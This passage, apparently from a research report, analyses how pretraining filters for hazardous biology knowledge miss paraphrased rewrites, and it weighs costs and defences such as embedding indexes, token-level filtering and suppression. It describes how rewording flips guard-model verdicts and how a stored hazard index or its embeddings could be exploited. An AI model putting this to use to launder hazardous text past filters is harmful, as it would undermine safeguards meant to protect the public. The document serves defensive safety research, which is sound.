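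Later work has questioned how far this result holds. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), a survey, cites an experiment in which five rounds of paraphrasing cut retrieval accuracy by 75%. It adds that the paraphrases may have lost the original meaning by then. If so, a hazard filter wouldn't need to catch them.

Retrieval also works only for text from companies that keep a log, and Perrone and Romano class it as a method that needs the cooperation of whoever runs the model. A hazard index avoids this problem because the developer already has the source documents, no matter which model rewrote them.

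### False alarms on 410 million pages

O'Brien and colleagues' pretraining set has 409,935,485 documents. The strong blocklist already removes about 34.5 million of them. Matching with a false-positive rate of 1% would wrongly remove about 4.1 million if it ran on the full set. If it ran after the blocklist, it would check only the remaining 375 million documents and wrongly remove about 3.8 million.

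Precision depends on how common hazardous rewrites are, which nobody has measured. If one in a thousand of the remaining pages were a rewrite and the index caught 80% of them, it would flag 300,000 rewrites and 3.8 million other pages, a precision of about 7%. If one in 100,000 were a rewrite, it would flag 3,000 rewrites and precision would be under 0.1%.

Even such poor precision might be acceptable. The strong blocklist removed far more and barely hurt general performance, so removing another 1% would probably do little harm. The loss would fall mainly on harmless biology pages, however, because they most resemble the index.

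The 1% rate may also be an overestimate for ordinary web pages. A news story about football is much less similar to a virology paper than a person's answer is to a model's answer to the same question, so a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of closely related texts should flag far fewer unrelated ones. Measuring the actual rate would require a test on real crawled pages.

A developer that doesn't want to lose the harmless pages can add a judge model, as both Nvidia and Spiesberger and colleagues did for test questions. Documents in this corpus average about 1,220 tokens, so reading 4.1 million pages, each with its closest match from the index, would take about 10 billion tokens. Running a model takes roughly two operations per parameter per token, so a judge with 70 billion parameters would need 1.4 × 10²¹ operations. That is about 4.5% of the 3.14 × 10²² that O'Brien and colleagues estimate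 for one training run, and over five times what their most compute-intensive filtering setup uses. A judge with eight billion parameters would need about 0.5% of the training run's compute.

### The cost of embedding a corpus

Before it can compare meanings, a developer has to embed every new document. Spiesberger and colleagues embedded 260 gigabytes of text in about two days on eight H100s, a type of Nvidia chip for AI. This gives a rough estimate for the 550 billion tokens that each of O'Brien and colleagues' models trained on:

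1. Two days on eight chips is 2 × 24 × 8 = 384 GPU-hours.
2. Krishna and colleagues estimate that a trillion tokens take up five terabytes, or five bytes per token. At that rate, 550 billion tokens take up 2,750 gigabytes.
3. The cost is 384 × 2,750 / 260, or about 4,060 GPU-hours.

One training run took 15,632 GPU-hours, so embedding the corpus would add about 26%. At four bytes per token, it would add 21%.

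A count of operations gives a similar answer. Training took about 8.3 operations per parameter per token, against about two for embedding. If E is the size of the embedding model and P the size of the model in training, the extra cost is:

embedding cost / training cost = 2E / 8.3P

Embedding the training text would take 28% as much compute as training on it, because Spiesberger and colleagues' embedding model has eight billion parameters, more than the 6.9 billion of the models that O'Brien and colleagues trained. For a 70-billion-parameter model trained on the same text, the figure would be under 3%. An embedding model with 400 million parameters would add only 1.4% to the compute needed to train a 6.9-billion-parameter model, though it might recognise fewer rewrites.

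Even the higher estimate is close to the 2,880 GPU-hours O'Brien and colleagues used for filtering, which took about a day and a half on 80 H100s. By their count, filtering required less than 1% as many operations as training, so the chips were probably idle for much of that time.

*Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), a survey, describes a much faster tool called SemHash, which deduplicated 1.8 million text records by meaning in 83 seconds on an ordinary processor. At that rate, 410 million documents would take a little over five hours. However, web pages may be much longer than those records, and the survey doesn't report what share of paraphrases SemHash catches.

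Searching the index takes less compute than building the embeddings. Comparing 410 million documents with 34.5 million index entries means about 1.4 × 10¹⁶ pairs. If each embedding has 1,000 numbers, comparing one pair takes about 2,000 operations, and the whole search takes about 0.1% of the operations in a training run. Clustering would reduce the compute needed. Splitting documents into passages, which the developer probably should do, would increase it.

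### Short passages and blended sources

*ManufactuBERT* (2025) used SemDeDup on web pages about manufacturing. It split long documents into 512-token chunks, embedded each chunk and averaged the embeddings. Averaging works well enough for finding pages that match from start to finish, but it can hide a single copied chunk.

Suppose one chunk of a page has exactly the same embedding as an index entry, and the other chunks are unrelated to the entry and to each other, with a cosine similarity of 0. If the page has m chunks, the similarity between its average embedding and the entry is:

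similarity = 1 / √m

The similarity is 0.5 for a page with four chunks and 0.32 for a page with ten, even though one chunk is a perfect match. If the unrelated chunks resemble each other, as they usually do on a real page, the similarity is lower still. Spiesberger and colleagues found almost no duplicates at such low scores, so the ten-chunk page would fall below any sensible threshold.

The same formula can roughly estimate similarity when a rewrite merges several sources. If a chatbot's answer draws equally on four unrelated papers and its embedding is close to their average, its similarity to each is about 0.5. In practice the papers would share a subject, so the similarity would be higher, but an unrelated review of the same field might score just as high. A judge that compares the answer with each paper separately could also find too little overlap with any one of them, so it would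 need to compare the answer with several of the closest matches together.

Embedding passages separately solves the problem of long pages but produces more false matches. At a false-match rate of 1% per passage, a harmless page with ten passages has a nearly 10% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰) of at least one false match. Keeping the rate for the whole page at 1% requires a rate of about 0.1% per passage, which means a higher threshold and lower recall.

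Very short passages are hard to match. In a store of two million entries, Krishna and colleagues' search caught fewer than a quarter of paraphrases when the query was 20 tokens long. Recall rose quickly with length and began to level off at about 50 tokens. The search would probably miss a forum post that repeats one dangerous sentence but catch a full paragraph.

### Hazards that were never in the index

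An index can match only rewrites of documents it contains. If a filter puts 98% of hazardous documents into the index and the search catches 80% of their rewrites, overall recall is 0.98 × 0.80, or 78%. This figure excludes rewrites of hazardous documents that the developer never crawled and of research published after the index was built.

This is less serious if the developer also runs its ordinary filter on every new page, because a rewrite then has to get past both the filter and the index. If the filter misses 40% of rewrites and the index misses 22%, and the misses are independent, only about 9% get through. The misses are unlikely to be fully independent, though. A retelling without technical terms is hard for both a blocklist and BM25 to catch. Also, a paper that the filter missed is absent from the index, and its rewrites may get past the filter for the same reason the paper did.

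The developer could widen the index by adding every rewrite it catches. This would help catch rewrites of rewrites, which might differ too much from the original paper to match it. But each false alarm would also become an entry and match more harmless pages, so the index could drift away from hazardous subjects. Letting only the filter or a judge approve new entries would slow the drift.

### Keeping a collection of dangerous documents

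An index of removed documents is a sorted collection of the text that a developer least wants to spread, and it would fit on a cheap memory stick. At 1,220 tokens per document and five bytes per token, 3.9 million documents take up about 24 gigabytes.

How much an index of removed documents adds to the danger depends on the filter. The documents come from the public web, and developers already hold raw crawls that contain them. EleutherAI's filtering code and pretraining data are public, so anyone could recreate its index by running the filter on the data. That index covers only proxy knowledge. If a company had a more precise filter for real weapons knowledge, its index would be more valuable to a thief, because it would save hours of searching and show which documents experts consider dangerous.

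Storing only the embeddings and deleting the text gives limited protection, because most of the original documents are still online. A thief who knows which embedding model the developer used can embed a public crawl and look for pages with a similarity of almost exactly 1 to the stolen entries, so the embeddings would work much like a list of web addresses. By the estimate above, embedding 550 billion tokens would take a few thousand GPU-hours, or far less with a small embedding model.

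Documents that are no longer online are safer, but an attacker might still recover text from their embeddings. Unlike hashes, embeddings are similar for similar texts, so an attacker can guess at a text, embed the guess and keep the changes that raise the similarity. How much text the attacker could recover would depend on the embedding model and the length of the text.

Deleting the text also makes the index less useful, because BM25 and a judge both need the original words. If the developer switches to a better embedding model, it has to embed the originals again, because embeddings from different models can't be compared. It is more practical to search with the embeddings and keep the text on a separate, closely guarded system, where the judge reads only the shortlisted pairs.

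Krishna and colleagues discuss the related risk that outsiders could learn about stored text by querying a detection service. They suggest admitting only trusted users, limiting the number of queries and returning only a yes or no. A developer checking its own crawls doesn't need to give outsiders access. That would change if several developers pooled their indexes. Each could then catch rewrites of documents that only the others had found, but pooling would also put more hazardous text in one place and let more people query it.

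## What a model learns from rewritten documents

A rewrite that gets past both the filter and an index of removed documents can still be harmless if a model learns little from it. When researchers trained models on reworded test questions, the models often improved more than half as much as they did with the originals. No published study appears to have made this comparison for documents removed by a hazard filter, and the closest experiment used deliberately incorrect rewrites.

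### Rewrites with deliberate errors

O'Brien and colleagues wanted to know whether teaching a filtered model false biology would protect it better than simply leaving the subject out. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, produce two altered versions of the WMDP-Bio proxy papers:

- The weakly corrupted version kept the basic biology but replaced advanced terms, names and numbers with wrong ones that would look plausible to a non-expert.
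- The strongly corrupted version kept the subject of each paragraph but replaced the information about it with school-level vocabulary about the parts of a cell. Much of the result was close to nonsense.

In a weakly corrupted paragraph about bread, "tremylases" might turn starch into "galdose" and dough might double in six hours at 51 degrees. Yeast would still feed on sugar, and gas would still make the dough rise.

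The researchers mixed these rewrites into the annealing data of models trained on data that had passed the strong filter. But EleutherAI's model card lists the rewrites under post-training, so it is not entirely clear when the models were trained on them.

Training on the rewrites often raised the filtered models' scores on the cloze test. The strong-filter model scored close to chance without them, so its scores would have fallen or stayed the same if the false biology had worked as intended. The only sign of a benefit was that the models seemed slightly slower to learn proxy knowledge in later fine-tuning, and this appeared only on multiple-choice questions.

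O'Brien and colleagues had not expected this, since false statements shouldn't teach a model true ones. They suspect that the biology-themed text made the models familiar enough with the subject to exploit shortcuts in the tests. They also think the errors were too inconsistent to form a coherent false belief. For example, if one rewrite has dough doubling at 51 degrees and another at 12, the model has no single wrong answer to learn.

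Other results make the shortcut explanation plausible. On the 405 questions left out of the robust set, the strong-filter model scored 49%, far above chance. The robust set probably still contains some questions with weaker shortcuts.

Annealing had a similar effect on the unfiltered model. It raised the model's score on the robust questions from 38.3% to 43.0% but barely changed its cloze score (36.1% to 36.3%), according to EleutherAI's model card. The annealing data includes many worked questions, so the model may have become better at multiple choice without learning much more proxy knowledge.

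Still, some true facts could have remained in the rewrites. The weakly corrupted version was designed to keep basic biology, and Claude may have missed some of the advanced facts it was supposed to change. Even a false sentence can put two related names together, which might help a model pick the right answer.

Training two more models would help separate these explanations, one on accurate rewrites of the proxy papers and the other on corrupted rewrites of ordinary biology papers. If the second model's scores rose as much as those of the models in the experiment, familiarity with biology would be the likely cause. Without such a comparison, the higher scores don't show that the models learned anything dangerous.

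A crawl full of garbled chatbot answers about biology could raise a model's WMDP-Bio score even if none of the answers contained a usable fact, which makes paraphrase laundering harder to find.

### Reworded questions against the originals

Studies of benchmark contamination give a cleaner comparison, because researchers have trained models on both accurate rewrites and the originals. In 2023, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 13B, a model now far behind the best, on reworded versions of the MMLU questions. After 16 passes through them, its score on the original questions had risen from 54.8% to 85.9%. Training on the original questions took it to 100%. The rewrites therefore produced about 69% of the possible gain:

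(85.9 − 54.8) / (100 − 54.8) = 0.69

The same calculation works for their other tests. The programming results are for CodeLlama 13B, a version of Llama 2 for code, and the rest are for Llama 2 13B. Training on the original test questions gave 100% in every case.

| Test and type of rewrite | Score before | Score after training on rewrites | Share of the gain from originals |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-8K (school mathematics), reworded | 28.7% | 95.3% | 93% |
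| HumanEval (programming), rewritten in Python | 36.0% | 81.1% | 70% |
| MMLU, reworded in English | 54.8% | 85.9% | 69% |
| MMLU, translated into Chinese | 54.8% | 80.9% | 58% |
| HumanEval, translated into C | 36.0% | 48.2% | 19% |

The model generally learned less from rewrites that changed the original more. Translating the programming problems from Python into C removed most of the benefit, but Chinese versions of the MMLU questions still helped a lot with the English ones. The model scored 89.9% when Yang and colleagues reworded the MMLU questions but not the answer options.

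These shares are rough. For MMLU and GSM-8K, the prompts for the original models included five worked examples, while those for the fine-tuned models included none. Scores also can't exceed 100%, so the original documents may have taught the models more than the test could measure. If so, the shares overstate how much the rewrites taught compared with the original documents.

The conditions were also ideal for learning, because the model was trained on the rewrites 16 times with no other data in between. The results show that a model can learn most of the original's content from a rewrite, but a single page in a huge corpus would have much less effect.

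### A smaller dose

Spiesberger and colleagues mixed semantic duplicates with ordinary training text. They first estimated how common duplicates are in Olmo 3's training data. Of the 0.1% of sampled texts most similar to an MBPP question, about 40% were duplicates of it, or about 4 in every 10,000 sampled texts.

They then applied this rate to MuSR, a set of reasoning problems built on short stories:

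1. They split 250 questions into two halves and wrote four semantic duplicates of each question in the first half.
2. They put these 500 duplicates into a set of 10,000 training examples, replacing 500 ordinary ones.
3. They fine-tuned three models on the mixture for ten passes, and trained another copy of each model on 10,000 ordinary examples.
4. They tested all the models on the original questions from both halves.

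The table shows how many percentage points higher the models trained on duplicates scored after ten passes.

| Model | Questions with duplicates in training | Held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 16.9 | 11.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | 13.2 | 9.9 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 15.3 | 11.4 |

The gains of 10 to 11 points on held-out questions can't come from remembered answers, because no duplicates of those questions were in the mixture. The models must have learned something about solving this type of problem. That would matter more for hazardous procedures that share a method than for isolated facts, since learning one fact seldom reveals another. The extra gain of 3 to 6 points on the duplicated questions better indicates what the models learned about particular questions.

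"Natural rate" understates the dose. The figure of 4 in 10,000 applies to each question separately, and the duplicates together made up 5% of the mixture. Over ten passes, a model was trained on 40 versions of each duplicated question, counting repeats. Olmo 3's own post-training data contained no MuSR duplicates. Part of Olmo's gain came from a fall in the comparison model's score on held-out questions, from 57.4% after five passes to 51.0% after ten.

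In a separate test, Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates without the ordinary examples. The benefit varied a great deal between benchmarks:

- On MuSR, semantic duplicates raised scores by about 20 points, much the same as exact copies did.
- On the Python exercises in MBPP, exact copies added 16.6 points on the copied questions but only 2.4 on the others. Semantic duplicates added 8.7 and 7.2 points.
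- On the logic puzzles in ZebraLogic, exact copies added 11.5 points on the copied questions. Paraphrases added only 2.3, which could be chance, and the most heavily altered duplicates lowered the score.

The MBPP result is the most useful for judging paraphrase laundering. The model learned about half as much about the specific exercises from rewrites as from exact copies, but apparently more about how to solve similar ones.

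Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on texts that had similar embeddings to benchmark questions but didn't duplicate them. Its MuSR and MBPP scores barely changed, and its ZebraLogic score fell from 36.9% to 22.9%. A page on the same subject as a removed document may therefore teach a model little of what the document contained.

This seems to conflict with O'Brien and colleagues' finding that corrupted biology papers raised test scores. The results may differ because Olmo 3 had already trained on stories, code and puzzles, whereas the filtered models had trained on little advanced biology and could improve more from any text about it.

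### One wording or several

A removed document could return as several differently worded rewrites. Spiesberger and colleagues' Olmo test provides weak evidence that variety helps. Training on four identical copies of each question left the score on held-out questions at 51.2%, almost the same as training on no copies, while four varied duplicates raised it by 11.4 points. But the difference between the two kinds of duplicates was not statistically significant, and the Qwen models showed no clear difference.

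Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) found a much larger effect for facts in *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.1*. They invented 100,000 people and wrote biographies giving details such as each person's birth date, university and employer. They pretrained small models from scratch on the biographies, fine-tuned them to answer questions about half of the people, and tested them on the other half.

A model trained on one biography per person could reproduce the biographies but answered only about 10% of the questions correctly. A model trained on five differently worded biographies per person, with the sentences in varying order, answered about 97% correctly.

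Allen-Zhu and Li examined the models' internal activity to find out why. When a fact about a person always appears in the same sentence, the model tends to link it to the words that come before it. When the wording varies, the model links the fact to the person's name, so it can recall the fact in a new context. Similarly, a model that has read only "At 27 degrees Celsius the dough doubles in about an hour" might complete that sentence but fail to answer "How warm should dough be?"

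Five rewrites of a paper may therefore be worse than five copies of it. Ordinary deduplication adds to this concern because it removes the identical copies but leaves the rewrites.

The gap is probably smaller for real corpora than for invented biographies. Allen-Zhu and Li also found that when some people had several biographies, the model got better at recalling facts about people who had only one. Web text already states many facts in many ways, so a model trained on it may be able to recall facts from a paper that nobody has rewritten.

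### How often a model must see a fact

Even the varied biographies appeared many times during training, whereas a stray rewrite might appear once. In *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.3* (2024), Allen-Zhu and Li found that a model could store about two bits of knowledge per parameter when it saw each fact 1,000 times, but only about one bit when it saw each fact 100 times. These figures describe total storage, so they don't give a minimum number of exposures for a single fact.

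They still give a rough sense of scale. Suppose a model needs 100 exposures to learn a fact and is trained once on its corpus. If the filter catches 60% of rewrites, people would have to post 250 rewrites containing the fact for 100 to get through. If it catches 97.4%, the worst-case estimate for EleutherAI's blocklist, they would have to post about 3,800. That many rewrites are unlikely for an obscure result from one paper but quite possible for a fact that appears in hundreds of papers.

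How much a model memorises from a set of documents also depends on their share of the training data. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies with ordinary web text. When the biographies made up less than a certain share of the mixture, the models memorised almost none of them, even with long training. Above that share, the models quickly memorised many more. The threshold was lower for larger models.

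If hazardous rewrites behave the same way, a small number that get past the filter might have almost no effect on one model but a large effect on a bigger one trained on the same corpus. A developer that tested its filter only on small models could then underestimate the damage from missed rewrites.

### Fine-tuning on 300 million tokens

O'Brien and colleagues tested how well filtered models resist being taught the missing knowledge. They fine-tuned the models on the WMDP-Bio proxy papers for up to 10,000 steps and about 305 million tokens, which took some 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips. Afterward, the filtered models still had less proxy knowledge than the unfiltered model. Previous safeguards, added after pretraining, had typically failed within a few hundred steps.

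The filtered models did learn something, so "resistant" here means that they recovered slowly. Poor comprehension can't be the main reason, because in another test the filtered models did well on questions about proxy papers when the prompt included the paper's abstract. A filtered model with a search tool could likewise use a rewrite it finds online without having trained on it.

The slow recovery makes small leaks less worrying. A thousand missed rewrites averaging 1,220 tokens, the average document length in the pretraining corpus, would contain about 1.2 million tokens, or 0.4% of the tokens used to fine-tune the filtered models. Matching the full amount would take about 250,000 such documents.

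Real removed documents might also teach less than the WMDP papers did. In the ICLR version of their paper, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned models on the 80,000 documents with the highest classifier scores among those the filter had removed from the annealing data. For the same number of tokens, these documents raised WMDP-Bio scores less than the WMDP papers did, especially on the cloze test. However, the comparison favours the WMDP papers because the WMDP-Bio questions were drawn from them.

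O'Brien and colleagues caution that 300 million tokens isn't much in absolute terms. Someone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning can probably run thousands more at little extra cost. The researchers expect good data to be harder to get than the extra compute, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make. Paraphrase laundering would give a developer hazardous text for free, though scattered among ordinary pages.

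### Fine-tuning and pretraining

Fine-tuning is an imperfect guide to what a model would learn from the same text in pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues used very different settings in the two stages.

| | Fine-tuning test | Pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum learning rate (how strongly each step changes the model) | 0.00002 | 0.0003 |
| Tokens per step | about 33,000 | about 4.2 million |
| Proxy text in each step | all of it | a small part, if any |
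| Passes through the text | two | slightly more than one for filtered models |

Some of these differences suggest that the fine-tuning test overstates the danger of a leak. In that test, every step trained the models on the same subject. In pretraining, an average-length rewrite would share its training step with more than 3,000 other documents, and the model could forget the rewrite's content before it trained on another one.

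In other ways, fine-tuning may understate the danger. The learning rate was up to 15 times higher in pretraining, and a model that is still forming its general knowledge of biology may store new facts more easily. The fine-tuned models also saw each paper only twice, in the same words. Allen-Zhu and Li's results suggest that spreading the same number of tokens over many different rewrites could produce better recall.

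The reported results are also averages over four runs. Two of these used LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. If the models learned less with LoRA than with full fine-tuning, the averages understate how much the more successful runs recovered.

EleutherAI's extra weak filter, which let through many documents that the strong filter removed, provides some evidence from pretraining itself. The model card gives the resulting scores.

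| Filter | Robust questions | Cloze test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% |
| Extra weak | 38.0% | 29.4% |
| Weak in both phases | 35.3% | 25.7% |
| Strong | 35.4% | 24.4% |

The extra weak filter gave back about two fifths of the cloze score that the strong filter had taken away:

(29.4 − 24.4) / (36.3 − 24.4) = 0.42

With the higher-threshold filter, the model recovered about a third of its lost performance on the robust questions. With the weak filter, which has a lower threshold, it recovered very little. Most of the recovered knowledge therefore seems to have come from documents that the classifier scored between 0.0105 and 0.5.

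Each test had about 1,000 questions and each filter had only one training run, so the difference on the cloze test is probably real, but the smaller difference on the robust questions could be chance. The extra weak filter kept about 31 million pretraining documents that the strong filter removed. These were ordinary web pages and papers, most of them probably harmless, with an unknown number of rewrites among them. The result shows that a leak this large in pretraining can restore a measurable amount of knowledge.

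## What missed rewrites do to a filtered corpus

A corpus can contain many rewrites of one removed document, so even a high-recall filter can leave a lot of hazardous text behind.

### Counting what is left

A simple model gives a sense of scale. Its numbers are only an illustration, since nobody has measured how many rewrites of hazardous documents are online. Suppose a crawl contains H hazardous source documents and k rewrites of each. If the filter's recall is r on source documents and s on rewrites, the number of hazardous documents left is:

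documents left = H(1 − r) + Hk(1 − s)

The table uses 1,000 source documents, ten rewrites of each, and a recall of 98% on the source documents, which is about what EleutherAI's blocklist achieved.

| Recall on rewrites | Source documents left | Rewrites left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 20 | 200 | 220 |
| 97% | 20 | 300 | 320 |
| 90% | 20 | 1,000 | 1,020 |
| 70% | 20 | 3,000 | 3,020 |

In the first row, the filter catches rewrites at the same rate as source documents, yet 11 times as many documents get through as would without rewrites. Raising recall on rewrites by one percentage point removes another 100 documents, while the same gain on source documents removes 10. With k rewrites per source, a one-point gain in recall on rewrites removes k times as many documents as the same gain on sources.

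The model counts a lay retelling the same as a close rewrite, so the totals may overstate how much hazardous detail gets through.

If a filter with recall s misses rewrites independently, the chance that at least one of a source document's k rewrites survives is 1 − sᵏ. With ten rewrites, that chance is 26% at 97% recall and 97% at 70% recall.

### Clustered misses

The misses are probably correlated. Rewrites of a paper with few blocklist terms tend to pass the filter together, and a classifier whose training data left out a subfield may miss everything derived from papers in that subfield.

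Correlation doesn't change the average number of documents left, but it changes which sources they come from. These are three ways to get a recall of 70% on the 10,000 rewrites:

| Pattern of misses | Sources with a surviving rewrite | Surviving rewrites per leaked source |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 972 | 3.1 |
| 95% recall for half the sources, 45% for the rest | 700 | 4.3 |
| All ten rewrites caught or all ten missed | 300 | 10 |

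Clustering keeps more subjects out of the corpus entirely. But the model sees each leaked subject in more wordings, which should make the facts easier to learn.

Clustering also makes filters harder to test. With 97% recall and complete clustering, only 30 of the 1,000 sources would leak. A developer who checked every rewrite of 50 random sources would have about a 22% chance of finding no leaks.

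Some evidence suggests that rewording a document can change a filter's verdict. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) tested six guard models, which screen a chatbot's inputs or outputs, on paraphrases that kept the original meaning. Paraphrasing changed their verdicts on under 1% of texts they had confidently rated safe, 24% to 83% of ambiguous texts, and 36% to 75% of texts they had confidently rated unsafe.

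If the verdict depended only on a text's content, confident ratings would rarely flip. The high flip rate for unsafe texts suggests that misses are only partly clustered by source text, because a filter may miss one rewrite and catch another of the same text. But the groups are based on the guard models' own ratings, so some of the "unsafe" texts may have been harmless. Some groups may also have been very small, given flip rates such as 75.00% and 83.33%.

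### A few missed documents

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, measured how the benefit of filtering changes as a filter misses more of its target. They trained a 64-million-parameter model on short stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted subject. Because they knew the language of every story, they could leave an exact share of the Spanish ones in the training data. The benefit fell quickly when even a few Spanish stories remained.

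They also tested an alternative that doesn't delete the unwanted text. It reserves a small part of the network for that text:

1. Text labelled as unwanted updates only the reserved part.
2. Text labelled as wanted updates only the rest, with the reserved part switched off.
3. Unlabelled text can update both.
4. After training, the developer sets the reserved part to zero.

Unlabelled Spanish stories still mostly updated the reserved part of the model, so the last step also removed much of what the model had learned from them. As the share of missed stories grew, this method lost effectiveness more slowly than filtering did. In a larger test on Wikipedia, with biology as the unwanted subject, the method slowed general training by about 6%.

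This is promising for missed rewrites, since the method doesn't need to recognise every one. But Spanish has many words that never occur in English, which probably makes the two easy for the network to separate. A rewrite in everyday words would be harder to separate from ordinary text.

### Filtering tokens instead of documents

Neil Rathi and Alec Radford studied imperfect filters in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. They used medicine as a stand-in for a hazardous subject and tried to remove it while keeping biology. Their models had between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters and trained on educational web pages.

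A document-level filter keeps or deletes a whole page, while a token-level filter scores each token using the text on both sides of it. Rathi and Radford then applied either loss masking or removal to the medical tokens. Loss masking leaves the tokens in the model's input but doesn't train the model to predict them. Removal also replaces them with a placeholder, so they never appear in the input.

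They measured the effect as a compute slowdown, which is the compute used to train the filtered model divided by the compute an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. For the largest models, the slowdown was over 7,000 with token removal and around 30 with document filtering.

The gap was smaller on exam questions. Models trained with either kind of filtering scored around chance on two sets of medical questions, although the token-filtered models did somewhat worse on one of those sets and on a third.

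Deleting whole documents works less well partly because many ordinary web pages mix medical text with other text. Only about 23% of the pages had no medical tokens, and 37% were more than one-tenth medical. The remaining 40% or so had a small amount of medical text, which a document filter would mostly leave in. The filter would also delete a lot of harmless text, since only about half of the tokens in the pages it flagged were medical.

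Short passages can affect what a model learns. Rathi and Radford cite GPT-2, an early OpenAI model whose English training pages contained only occasional bits of French, yet researchers could still get some basic French out of it.

Token filtering could therefore work especially well when a rewrite is only part of a page. People often paste a chatbot's answer into a longer text, such as a baker's 500-word post about a day at work that includes the bread paragraph. The post as a whole might score well below a document filter's threshold, but a token filter could remove the 49 words about yeast and maltose and keep the rest.

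Nobody has shown that this works for rewrites. Rathi and Radford trained their classifier on academic papers and web pages and did not test it on paraphrases. Surrounding text might help the classifier recognise a passage that uses few technical terms, but it could also miss a lay retelling for the same reasons a document classifier would.

### Noisy labels and lower thresholds

Rathi and Radford also made their token filter worse on purpose. Their best classifier agreed with the reference labels on 89% of tokens. They flipped some of its decisions at random, so that medical tokens stayed in and harmless ones came out, and trained models of up to 521 million parameters on the results. If a is the classifier's accuracy and f the share of decisions flipped, the error rate is:

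error rate = 1 − a(1 − f) − f(1 − a)

Flipping 5% of decisions raises the error rate from 11% to about 15%. The first few percentage points of extra error made filtering much less effective, and each further point had a smaller effect.

Missed rewrites might do more damage than random flips at the same error rate. Random flips leave scattered words of medical text, many of them useless out of context, whereas a missed rewrite leaves a coherent passage. Clustered misses leave several passages on the same subject. But the random flips also removed harmless text, which may account for part of their effect.

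Lowering the threshold can make up for a poor classifier. Rathi and Radford found that a filter set to remove more tokens catches nearly all of the medical text and still leaves enough harmless text for a sufficiently large model to learn from. The models lost some general ability, but the trade-off between removing medical knowledge and keeping general knowledge improved with scale. A developer with a small model or little data to spare would lose more general ability for the same protection.

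Token classifiers also learned better from poor training labels. When Rathi and Radford trained a strong classifier on labels from a weak one, the token-level version was more accurate than the weak classifier, but the document-level version was less accurate. Token classifiers trained on labels for whole documents or sentences were only slightly worse than those trained on token labels. This could help with rewrites, because a developer could label whole rewritten documents without marking each hazardous passage.

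It is unclear whether missed documents are more or less of a problem for larger models. In these experiments, filtering became more effective as models got larger. But Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few samples a filter misses.

### Training against the subject

*DETER* adds a second defence. Glarou and Jaggi ranked documents by medical content, removed the highest-ranked ones, which made up 20% of the corpus's tokens, and trained on the rest. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on the most medical documents, which made the model worse at predicting them. This adds about 2% to training compute and a third to a half to memory use.

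The filtered model with about one billion parameters needed only 0.10 million tokens of medical papers, or 2.09 million with suppression, to match an unfiltered model at predicting such papers. At 1,220 tokens per document, the average in O'Brien and colleagues' corpus, that is roughly 80 documents, or 1,700 with suppression. The illustration above left 320 or 3,020 documents in the filtered corpus.

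The comparison probably overstates the danger of stray rewrites, because the fine-tuning covered a single subject. Some of the recovery may also have come from the model learning how medical papers are written. Even after much longer fine-tuning, the suppressed model did worse on medical questions than the filtered one.

A document that the classifier misses weakens both defences, because the model trains on it as usual and never trains against it. Suppression can then help only if its effect spreads from the documents it uses to other texts on the subject. It did spread to medical papers and exam questions outside the training data, which suggests that it might also spread to missed rewrites. Suppression helped a small model of 113 million parameters even without filtering, though combining the two worked better. Glarou and Jaggi suspect that a larger model might be able to retain the medical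 knowledge despite suppression.

Glarou and Jaggi's classifier averages the embeddings of a document's chunks, as *ManufactuBERT* did, so it could overlook a rewrite inside a longer page. They did not systematically vary the classifier's quality, and they leave open how sensitive their method is to the classifier's mistakes.

### Four responses to missed rewrites

A developer who finds that its filter misses rewrites has several options, and they catch different things.

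| Response | Rewrites it is most likely to catch | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Lower the threshold | Those that scored just below the old one | Harmless text on nearby subjects |
| Retrain the classifier on rewrites | Those in styles or formats it had not seen | Making and checking the rewrites |
| Filter tokens | Hazardous passages in mostly harmless pages | Running a classifier on every token |
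| Re-run new filters on old crawls | Those that an older filter let through | Another filtering pass, then a new model |

Lowering the threshold is the easiest option to try, because a developer that has kept the classifier's scores doesn't need to run it again. The loss of general ability can be small. When O'Brien and colleagues used their lower threshold in both training phases, the model averaged 57.4% on four general tests, compared with 56.1% for the unfiltered model. But a lower threshold won't catch rewrites that never reach the classifier.

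Retraining the classifier on rewrites goes further, because it can change how the classifier ranks documents. Tests on AI-text detectors suggest that the benefit partly carries over to paraphrases by models whose text wasn't in the training data. Training the classifier takes very little compute, but generating synthetic text takes more. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that generating it used 1.33 × 10²⁰ operations, about half of the compute for their whole filtering project and over 20 times as much as training the classifier. That is only 0.4% of the compute for one of their training runs, so a developer could generate rewrites with several models. Checking that the rewrites kept the hazardous detail may be harder, because it requires experts or a judge model that is reliable on the subject.

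Token filtering takes more compute per page because it has no blocklist to clear most documents first. Rathi and Radford's classifier joins two models, one reading forwards and one backwards. If each has 224 million parameters, running both over O'Brien and colleagues' training text would take about 1.6% of the compute for their training run, roughly twice the share their own filter took. For a model ten times as large trained on the same text, the share would be about 0.16%. The bigger obstacle is that the classifier has to distinguish hazardous knowledge from harmless science within a single page, which may be harder than separating medicine from everything else.

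None of these improvements affects data that an older filter has already approved, so the developer also has to run the new filter on old crawls. This takes little compute. Applying both stages of EleutherAI's filter to all the training data took about 7.7 × 10¹⁹ operations, or 0.25% of the compute for a training run. Filtering the old crawls again would also find source documents that the old filter missed, which the developer could add to an index of removed documents.

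Replacing the model is the expensive part of fixing a missed rewrite. A new filter can't remove what a finished model has learned, and a developer can't recall weights it has already released. Switching filters partway through training recovers only some of the benefit. When Rathi and Radford started filtering 40% of the way through training, filtering was about ten times less effective than filtering from the start. A developer that already planned to train a new model avoids most of this cost if it re-runs the filter before training starts.
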